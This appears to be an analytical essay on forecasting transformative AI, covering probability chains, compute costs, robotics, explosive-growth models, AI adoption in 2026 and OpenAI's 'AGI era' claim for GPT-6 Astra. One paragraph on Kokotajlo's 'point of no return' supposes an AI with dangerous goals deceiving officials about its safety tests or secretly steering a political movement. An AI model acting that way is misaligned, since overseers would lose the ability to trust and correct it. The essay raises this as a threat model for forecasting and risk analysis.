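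| Steps removed | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Robots | 0.67% |
| Robots and cost | 4.2% |
| Robots, cost, chips and power | 9.0% |
| Robots, cost, chips and power, faster learning | 23% |
| All of these and the five possible delays | 60% |

Dropping the four steps multiplies the estimate by 57. Dropping only the cost step multiplies it by about six, and dropping only the robot step multiplies it by less than two. So most of the pessimism comes from the definition, but more from requiring "human cost" than from including physical work.

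Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would probably have given text-based AGI a probability even higher than 23%. Their 60% is for algorithms that could learn nearly any human task, including physical ones. In their figures for wars and other delays, they also assumed that transformative AGI would arrive close to the deadline, when a delay of a few years is enough to miss it. Sanders said the odds of AGI by 2043 were "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI.

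One reader questioned whether the contest called for such a strict reading. The rules also said that Open Philanthropy was really interested in the existential threat that advanced AI might pose. A superhuman AGI could be dangerous without being cheap or having robots. Dropping those two requirements from the same calculation gives a probability of 4%, or 9% if the AGI also doesn't need many more chips. That seems a fair reading of what the organisers wanted to know, though it doesn't match the wording of their question.

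The AI Impacts survey from the same year asked for the chance of success within twenty years, so its answers can be compared with the essay's estimate for 2043. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of machines that could do every task and a 2% chance of machines that could do every occupation. The essay's estimate is 2.3% with the chip step and the five delays removed, which makes its question more like one about feasibility. That is far below the survey's median for tasks but close to its median for occupations.

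### The price of an hour's work

To estimate the cost of a human-equivalent worker, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first estimated how much computation the brain does. They used work in which other researchers had trained artificial networks to imitate a single biological neuron. The size of such a network roughly indicates how much computation the neuron does, and from this they estimated about a million operations a second for each synapse. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, so the total is 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second.

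At Epoch AI's figure for 2023, about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, that much computation would cost $900,000 to $9 million an hour. The price has to fall by a factor of 36,000 to 360,000, or about five orders of magnitude, to reach $25 an hour.

The 2043 essay considers computing requirements for AGI from 10^16 to 10^25 operations a second, rather than assuming that AGI would need exactly as much computation as a brain. It combines these with different assumptions about how much cheaper computation would become. The 16% is the resulting chance that the price drops below $25 by 2043. One reader using the essay's calculator found that much of the 16% came from cases in which AGI needs less than a thousandth of the essay's figure for the brain.

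Cotra also based her estimate on the brain, but she assumed that a transformative model would need only about 10^16 operations a second, which would cost $90 an hour at 2023 prices. If she was right, the price had to fall less than fourfold, and the cost step was close to certain within twenty years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000, which matters far more than any plausible error in the price of chips.

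Self-driving cars provide a rough test of the essay's estimate of the brain's computation. One critic suggested that driving uses at least 1% of the brain, which by the essay's figures is 10^18 or 10^19 operations a second. Existing self-driving cars used about 10^14. If the brain figure were a good guide, the cars shouldn't have been able to drive. Sanders called this an excellent argument and said the estimate might need revising. But he pointed out that the cars still coped badly with crowded car parks, snow and unmapped roads, and that these abilities might need far more computation. That may be true, but a forecast that allows for requirements nine orders of magnitude apart is hard to test with any single example.

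Sanders accepted that the brain estimate could reasonably be one or two orders of magnitude lower, which he thought would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The final estimate would still be below 1%, and it would rise to only 2.5% even if the cost step were certain. Critics who argue for a much higher number therefore have to dispute other steps as well.

Prices since then are mixed evidence. Per token, AI was cheap enough from the start. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 at $60 per million output tokens, so $25 bought roughly 300,000 words, far more than anyone can write in an hour. A critic made this point at the time. GPT-5, a much better model, cost $10 per million output tokens in August 2025.

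But an employer pays for finished work, and an agent may use many tokens on a project that the client rejects. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of the cost per accepted project. The table shows the most an agent could spend on each project, divided by the share of projects that evaluators accepted.

| Agent | Spending limit per project | Projects accepted | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
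| Manus (2025) | $30 | 2.5% | $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | $150 | 15.8% | $950 |

The median freelancer charged $200, or about $17 an hour. The agents were cheaper per attempt but three to six times as expensive per success. These costs are upper limits, because an agent may stop before it has spent its budget. But agents probably succeed at the easier projects, for which a freelancer might charge less than $200. If Fable 5.2, which completed 41.3% of projects in late 2026, had the same $150 limit as Fable 5, it would cost about $360 per success.

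The limit per attempt rose as much as fivefold between the first agents and Fable 5, even though tokens were getting cheaper, because developers let the newer agents work longer and have their work checked. An average cost also means little for projects that no agent can complete, since AI doesn't yet have a price for them to compare with a wage. So by late 2026, AI cost far less than $25 an hour for a first draft of a report but still appeared to cost more than a person for a typical complete freelance project.

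### Robots, and learning by doing

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave robots a 60% chance, and told readers who thought robots unnecessary to use 100% instead. Sanders didn't think existing robots could do most physical jobs, even if a human-level mind controlled them. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent sensors.

The essay's best evidence was that remote-controlled robots are rare. Plenty of intelligent people would operate a robot for $1 an hour, yet almost nobody hires them. If intelligence were the only thing missing, companies could already supply it this way. The argument is clever because it separates the quality of the robot's body from the quality of the mind controlling it. It isn't conclusive, though, because a remote operator has to cope with signal delays and has little sense of touch, so some of the difficulty may lie in the connection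 and not in the robot.

One critic objected that the robot step has no fixed meaning, because how good the robots must be depends on how capable the AI is. A very capable AI might do most physical work with the robots of 2023, while a weak one would need robots with better bodies than ours. Another critic suggested that AI could hire people to do physical work for it. Sanders agreed that this would give AI great influence, but thought it silly to say that all human work had been automated if "everyone still has to go to work".

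Physical work also explains much of the 40% estimate for faster learning. A program can learn the board game Go in days by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. Traffic is much harder to simulate, and finding out what causes a crash is expensive. Sanders pointed out that self-driving cars had taken longer to learn than teenagers do, despite billions of dollars of investment. He also had trouble imagining how an AI would practise teaching children to swim. He extended the argument to some office jobs, noting that companies rarely appoint a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however intelligent the candidate is.

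Critics replied that thousands of copies can practise at once. Suppose a physical skill takes 10,000 hour-long rounds of practice, one after another, with many copies practising in each round. Training then takes a little over a year. The developer can then copy the trained model to every other machine, whereas each new surgeon has to train for years. Copying seems to meet the objection for skills that are the same everywhere, such as laying bricks. It helps less when each attempt depends on the result of the last, as in managing a company through a recession.

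Driving is the physical job with the clearest record since 2023. That year, Sanders was taking Cruise's driverless taxis around San Francisco and expected them to spread slowly, city by city. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, but its rival Waymo has expanded to several American cities. Sanders said he would leave his forecast unchanged if driverless taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere. He would raise it considerably if the cars could quickly learn to drive in a country with different signs and rules. So far, they seem to be spreading slowly, as he expected. METR did find that the difficulty of the driving AI can handle has grown rapidly, but Epoch AI still describes robotics as lagging behind other kinds of AI.

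### What multiplication leaves out

If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. Several critics invoked the "multiple-stage fallacy", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. With enough stages, any event can be given a tiny probability, including events that later happen.

Sanders replied that the steps were general enough to apply to any route to transformative AGI, and asked critics which routes he had missed. One commenter defended the method, noting that businesses use it successfully to predict how many website visitors will buy something. But a business can measure how many people drop out at each stage, and nobody had such data for AGI.

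Critics also argued that the steps aren't independent, since better AI makes investors keener to build chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for this, as their 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded and would otherwise have been much lower. But they may not have allowed for it enough. Much of their concern about war was that China might invade Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, made all of the most advanced AI chips. A critic pointed out that if the world has massively expanded chip production, less of it will be in Taiwan. Sanders thought this was a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on where factories were in 2023.

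A subtler problem is that success at one step can make up for failure at another. If algorithms turn out to be a thousand times more efficient than expected, there is less need for cheap chips. One critic compared the essay's method to requiring each of five random quantities to be above average, which happens one time in 32, when only their total needs to be. Conditional probabilities don't fix this by themselves. Sanders answered that the essay's estimate for the chip step averaged over a wide range of computing needs, and the essay did much the same for cost. The criticism therefore applies less to those steps than to the robot step, where the essay used a single probability for a requirement that depends heavily on how good the AI is.

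The most damaging criticism is that the estimate leaves out surprises that could bring transformative AGI forward. The last five steps list only things that could delay it. A critic proposed three events that could speed it up: an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by the deadline in a world that would otherwise miss it, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it is still over 3%.

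To keep the total below 1%, the combined chance of all such rescues must be under about 0.6%. It is very hard to be that confident about twenty years of technology. Some of the good surprises may already be in the estimates for the first five steps, so adding them in full probably counts them twice. Still, Sanders agreed that including them gives much higher numbers and said it was "very reasonable to do so". This seems to undermine the "<1%" in the title, though not the broader view that the target is much harder than AGI.

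### Could AI build the robots and chips?

The chip step would matter even if running AI were cheap. At Cotra's figure of 10^16 operations a second per worker, replacing a billion workers would take 10^25 operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 did about 10^15, so this would need ten billion chips, or about a quarter as many if they ran around the clock. The essay's figure for the brain would require at least 10,000 times as many chips.

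Critics expected AI systems to be designing chips, improving algorithms and controlling factory robots well before transformative AGI, so the later steps should go much faster than past experience suggests. Sanders agreed that AI would improve gradually and speed up research, but expected the work that AI does badly to slow down the rest. In a standard economic model where AI research depends equally on labour and equipment, making researchers four times as productive only doubles output. He added that millions of clever people could already be working on AI but companies choose not to hire them, so intelligence may not be the bottleneck.

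That last point is weaker than it looks, because people need salaries and years of training, while an AI company could copy a trained model immediately and run it all night. But Sanders was right that the first AGI can't help build the computers needed for its own training, which he thought might take between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations. Any help would have to come from weaker systems.

Computing capacity has grown quickly without AI doing most of the labour. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.6 times a year, it would grow about 14,000-fold in a decade. Keeping that up would take more and more factories and power stations. Local opposition is already an obstacle to new data centres, which would still need planning permission even if AI could design better chips very quickly.

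## Economic growth as the definition

The 2043 essay defined its target by what machines could do and at what price. Other forecasters define transformative AI by its result, a jump in the growth of world output, without specifying what the AI must be able to do. Any system that caused the jump would qualify, whether it was a text-based AGI or a program that only designed power stations. This definition is the closest to Karnofsky's original comparison with the industrial revolution.

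### From 5% to 30% a year

The most common threshold is "explosive growth", which forecasters define as growth of 30% a year, about ten times the average since 1900. Cotra's target for Bio Anchors was roughly the same. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether economics gave any reason to rule out explosive growth before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%, so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

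In a 2025 debate on AI timelines for Epoch AI, Barnett and Erdil used a much lower threshold of 5% growth for several years in a row. Barnett expected growth to pass it between about 2035 and 2040, and Erdil between about 2055 and 2060. Barnett thought 30% growth might come around 2045. Raising the threshold from 5% to 30% therefore moved his date by five to ten years, while he and Erdil were twenty years apart on the 5% threshold. They disagreed mostly about how soon AI would acquire common sense and the ability to carry out plans.

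| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Who uses the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the world's average since 1900 |
| 5% | 14 years | Barnett and Erdil's debate |
| 15% | 5 years | The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu |

A 5% growth threshold works better for the world than for a single country. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by catching up with richer countries. The growth of about 7.4% that Metaculus forecasters expect five years after AGI would meet the 5% threshold but not the 30% one.

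The higher figure is also stricter than the definition it is meant to express. In the data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.3% a year in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the last tenfold acceleration took five centuries. Growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because it continued for decades. If AI made the world twenty times richer in fifty years, most people would call that comparable to the industrial revolution, but growth would average only about 6% a year.

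### AI workers and the old growth loop

Davidson's main argument is that growth accelerated for most of history because of a feedback loop. Better ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Since 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year.

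AI workers could restore the loop, because a society can turn extra output into more of them. If an economy doubles its factories, machines and workers, human or artificial, it can run a second copy of everything, which alone would double output. The larger workforce also produces better ideas, which every factory can use at once, so output more than doubles and the next doubling takes less time.

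New ideas get harder to find, however. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much this matters with a simple equation:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is everything that people can build more of, including AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K does. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from research on the US economy that 10% more research effort eventually raises A by about 3%, an exponent of 0.32. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is more than 1, so β has to be above 0.68, which means that doubling K must raise output by at least 60%. If shortages of land or energy kept the increase to 50%, growth would slow over time.

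They doubt that such shortages would come soon enough to prevent explosive growth. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if output could expand only a hundredfold before shortages stopped it, growth of 30% a year could continue for over 17 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could become explosive without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. The condition is:

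c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost of the chips and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that society invests. They assume that the AI needs 10^15 operations a second, which is the researcher Joe Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. That puts c at about $15,000. At that cost, an investment rate of 20% is just enough, and many countries have invested more.

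This result is fragile because it depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, it would cost $150,000, and society would have to invest its entire output. The 2043 essay put the brain's computation at least 100,000 times higher, which gives a cost of at least $1.5 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu expected chips to get cheaper, but they left out the cost of robots. If every AI worker needed an industrial welding robot, which they say costs about $100,000, society would have to invest about 83% of its output. The argument is therefore far stronger for an economy of office work than for the actual one.

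Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He gave at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even. The growth experts in a survey that Davidson cites forecast, on average, that output per person would grow by 2.1% a year to 2100, and each was at least 90% sure that growth would stay below 5%. But they weren't asked to consider advanced AI, so their forecasts don't show what they would expect if it arrived.

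### If text work were free

Both sets of explosive-growth arguments assume AI that can replace people in nearly all work. A text-based AGI can't, so its effect on growth depends on how much the remaining work limits output. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements. For example, a hospital with unlimited help keeping records still needs nurses, and eventually more help with records adds nothing.

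Suppose that text tasks account for a share s of output, and that AI multiplies the amount of text work by x while everything else stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, output compared with today's is:

Y = 1/(s/x + 1 − s)

As text work becomes free, x grows without limit, s/x approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1 − s). Output can rise to 1.5 times its present level if text tasks are a third of the economy, and can double if they are half. Most of the gain comes early. If text tasks are a third of the economy, ten times as much text work raises output to 1.43 times its present level, and further improvement in the AI can add at most another 5%.

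With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = x^s, so output has no ceiling. If text were a third of the economy, a thousand times as much text work would raise output tenfold, and a million times as much would raise it a hundredfold.

Holding inputs fixed is pessimistic, because lawyers and accountants replaced by AI would look for other jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu let all the freed people and equipment move to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI takes over half the tasks, the other half get twice the resources, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 4. In general, the ceiling becomes 1/(1 − s)². Assuming full reallocation is too optimistic in the short run, since a tax lawyer can't start work as a nurse next month.

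| Elasticity | A third of output becomes free | Half becomes free | Half becomes free and all freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.45 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.87 | 15 times | 103 times | 207 times |
| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Nobody knows which row applies. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, but these measure how well equipment substitutes for workers, which may differ from how well one task substitutes for another. For an economy that is half text, that range implies a ceiling between 1.8 and 103 times present output. Even at the top of the range, a million times as much text work would get output less than halfway to the ceiling.

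An elasticity around 0.5 supports the view that text-based AGI would bring a substantial but temporary boost to growth. If AI made half of the economy's work free over twenty years and nothing else changed, the resulting doubling of output would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 3% to between 6% and 7% before it fell back. If text-based work is only a third of the economy, growth would be just over 5%. Text-based AGI would therefore pass Barnett and Erdil's threshold but fall far short of Davidson's. For a doubling of output to produce 30% growth, it would have to happen within about three years.

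The case that text-based AGI alone could cause explosive growth is stronger if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is close to 1, or if text-based AGI would soon lead to machines that do the other tasks. The share of tasks that AI takes over matters as much as the elasticity. If AI takes over 90% of all tasks and the freed resources move to the remaining 10%, output rises a hundredfold even with an elasticity of 0.5.

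This also makes early growth a poor guide to later growth. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, with an elasticity of 0.5 and resources that move freely. Growth from automation is 2% in the first year, about 4% once half of the tasks are automated and 23% once nine tenths are. An economist who extrapolated from the small effect in the early years would badly underestimate growth in the last ones, if AI ever gets that far.

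Bottlenecks can't explain the lowest forecasts by themselves. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, mention the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 2% of output free would raise total output by about that much. Acemoglu must therefore also expect AI to take over very little work in that time, or to save little money when it does.

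### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the bottlenecks into a simulation of the whole economy. Investment in chips and research produces better AI, which can do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and society invests part of the increase in AI again. *GATE* treats tasks as complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Users can assume either that workers move freely between tasks or that they never change jobs. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time.

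In these simulations, growth during the period of automation is 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3%. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70% of them. They had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back much more.

There is still a limit, because with GATE's elasticity, automating 30% of tasks can multiply the economy's effective labour by at most about 2.5, even if every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in five years. Sustaining high growth therefore requires AI to keep taking over more tasks, and GATE assumes that with enough computing power it eventually takes over all of them.

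The model's default settings gave 23% economic growth for 2027. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts found this hard to take seriously, and Potlogea and Ho also call it extremely unlikely. They reran the model with three sources of friction: developers gain only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't change jobs. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

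GATE's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little. They also think investors may know about obstacles that the model leaves out, which seems the more likely explanation.

Two of GATE's omissions are especially important for text-based AGI. The model has no delay while firms learn to use a new technology, and it lets AI without a body do every job, including roofing and nursing, so robots are never a constraint. It also leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, an omission that works in the other direction. Epoch AI warns against reading GATE's results as precise predictions. They help show what follows if AI can eventually do everything, but not whether AI that handles only text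 would be enough.

### Waiting for firms to change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake a successful test and the weapon changed the world at once. AGI would have neither property, because no level of ability stands out from the levels just below it, and a better model does nothing for the economy until people put it to work.

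A new AI model takes time to affect the economy because someone has to turn it into useful products, firms have to train staff and reorganise, and governments have to settle who is responsible for mistakes. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, with workers moving to tasks that machines haven't taken over yet. In their view, nobody can tell when a model is released whether it will be transformative, because that depends on how people use it. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

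The best reply is that firms may have to reorganise less for AI workers than they did for earlier technologies. A factory owner who bought electric motors had to rearrange the building around them. An AI that could do any remote job could start as a new employee does, by reading the same documents, using the same software and asking colleagues questions. Firms regularly hire people without reorganising. The AI could also do much of the reorganising, such as rewriting old software or training the staff.

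This is a good reply if the AI is that capable. It doesn't apply to the systems of late 2026, none of which met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when it tried them on its own work. These systems need people to prepare the task, supply the context and check the result, and arranging that is the kind of reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The length of the delay therefore depends on how capable an AI the forecaster has in mind.

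Laws could slow the adoption of even a perfect AI colleague. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous. They point out that Britain tried and failed to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country during the industrial revolution. But that is a weak comparison for rules about using AI within a country, because a hospital can't hide that it has no doctors as easily as smugglers could get a spinning machine out of Britain.

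### Business use in 2026

According to survey data in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, puts the share using AI in the second quarter of 2026 at just over 21%.

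The rate was about 9% in the middle of 2025, but much of the apparent doubling since then may come from a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Use was already growing quickly before the change. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a 68% rise in the year to September 2025.

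The answer also depends on whether the survey counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI around the start of 2026. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. This pattern fits the argument about reorganisation, because an employee can ask a chatbot for help without anyone's permission, while a firm has to decide what to change.

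If the share of American firms using AI kept rising at its pace in the first half of 2026, around three percentage points in five or six months, it would reach half in about 2031. That would be faster than the spread of electricity in factories. But the two milestones aren't equivalent, because a firm counts as an AI user whether it has rebuilt its whole operation around AI or only used it to draft one letter in the previous two weeks.

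AI use across industries resembles the bottleneck example. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* presents Census data in which information, professional services, education and finance are well ahead in using AI, while agriculture, transport and construction lag. AI is spreading fastest where the work is mostly text. If that continues, the industries that use AI least will increasingly determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

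### Growth may come too late to matter

The delay between a capability and its effect on output also underlies an argument against using growth as a target. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo wrote that forecasters who worry about AI should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. AI could cause both that loss and a jump in growth, but different abilities might be responsible, and each might take a different time to have its effect, so there is no particular reason to expect the two events to coincide.

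Kokotajlo describes several ways the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and someone has to build factories and win customers from established firms. A single AI that cost $1 million a day to run could do none of that, but it might still be worth the price as the secret strategist of a political movement. Rival governments might keep their best systems to themselves and off the market. Or an AI with dangerous goals might only have to persuade a few officials that its safety tests had worked.

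He also cites European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up noticeably until about 1850. Someone in 1600 who relied on output figures to judge the threat of conquest would have recognized it far too late.

The precedent shows that power can shift before growth in total output accelerates, which is all Kokotajlo needs from it. It doesn't show that this is likely with AI. Kokotajlo says that his arguments aren't conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. The figures for early world output are also very uncertain, as Davidson stresses, so the timing of the historical acceleration is only approximate.

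Growth could also stay low for reasons mostly unrelated to AI's capabilities. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing areas such as housing and medicine. Very capable systems could then exist for years without making most people much richer.

How much output has grown depends on which year's prices statisticians use to measure it. Suppose text work is half of the economy, its price falls to a thousandth of what it was, and people use a thousand times as much of it. Output has then risen about 500-fold at the old prices but only doubled at the new ones. Statisticians reduce this problem by updating the prices regularly, but a 30% threshold is still less objective than it sounds when prices are changing that fast.

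Kokotajlo's objection is strongest for people who want to prevent a disaster, because a target that comes after the disaster is useless to them. A finance ministry planning pensions, however, needs to know when incomes and tax revenue will rise. It would learn very little from the date when an AI gains political influence or writes its first perfect essay.

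## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that the AGI era has begun

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Only about a fifth of American businesses were using AI at the time. If Brockman was right, AGI has arrived before any second industrial revolution, which counts against the timing claim that one date serves for both. If he was wrong, or if the term "AGI" is too loose for anyone to tell, the episode is a much weaker test of that claim.

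### What Brockman claimed

Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, but he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He also predicted that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. So OpenAI made no formal declaration, and Brockman offered no test for whether Astra is AGI.

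His main reason was that Astra can operate a computer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that in 2015 OpenAI's founders already imagined an AI that would look at the screen and use the keyboard and mouse. Before Astra, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to use, and many programs offer no way to connect. A model that can work from the screen needs no connector. The ability to operate a computer is a threshold closer to Cotra's remote worker than to text-based AGI, because a model that only reads and writes text can't see which button to press.

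Brockman had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. He told Fortune (2026) that it had come in bits and pieces instead.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", though his company is a major partner of OpenAI. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both remarks, along with the doubts of Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales. Walsh would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and is confident that someone will find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his bar is very high, since an AI could fail at a children's game and still do most of the world's accounting.

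### What OpenAI has meant by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition resembles the jobs route in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but doesn't mention cost. It also doesn't exclude physical work. Fortune describes it as a definition that OpenAI "once" used and that covered "all" such work, but it is still in the charter, and the word there is "most".

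OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans they would be smarter than, and at what. She also objects that the charter's wording makes economic value the threshold for intelligence and leaves out care and ethical judgement. That seems a fair complaint about a definition of intelligence, but the emphasis on paid work is an advantage for forecasting an industrial revolution.

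OpenAI needed a contract, and the charter's wording was too vague for one. Willison (2026) traces the term "AGI" through the company's agreements with Microsoft in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once AGI existed, so a great deal of money depended on when that happened.

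According to documents obtained by The Information, a 2023 agreement said AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That is about 0.1% of one year's world output, so OpenAI could meet the test without changing the economy much. A system that cured most diseases would fail the test if OpenAI sold its services at cost. Profit can at least be measured, although someone would still have to judge whether a system was "able" to earn the money before it had done so.

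In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They said in February 2026 that the contractual definition was unchanged, but two months later they removed AGI's role in the payments. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* both state that OpenAI's revenue-share payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and Brockman's answer at the briefing supports that reading.

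Brockman's welcome to the AGI era came 129 days after that amendment. The newsletter Tech Trenches emphasizes the timing but concedes that it proves nothing about motive. One innocent explanation is that a remark about AGI could have started a dispute worth billions under the old contract, whereas the amendment let an executive say what he thought. But the amendment also removed the only procedure that would have required a group of outsiders to apply a written definition of AGI to a particular model.

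Astra doesn't seem to meet the charter's definition. OpenAI reported at launch that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business workflows across several applications. That is triple the 13.3% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is hard to describe as outperforming people. Astra also failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval result for Astra, but the firm Artificial Analysis ranked it below GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of that test, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

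None of these tests includes physical work, though early ideas of general intelligence usually did. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Under a later proposal, an AGI would be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped the physical part when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean a machine that could do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The claim that the AGI era has begun with Astra therefore reflects both progress since 1970 and a narrower definition of AGI.

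### One model, two scores

The most impressive result at the launch was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover what a guard does. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

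To measure efficiency, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores a model by comparing the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median among the people who finished that level. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives two sets of scores for the same model because it ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

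| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

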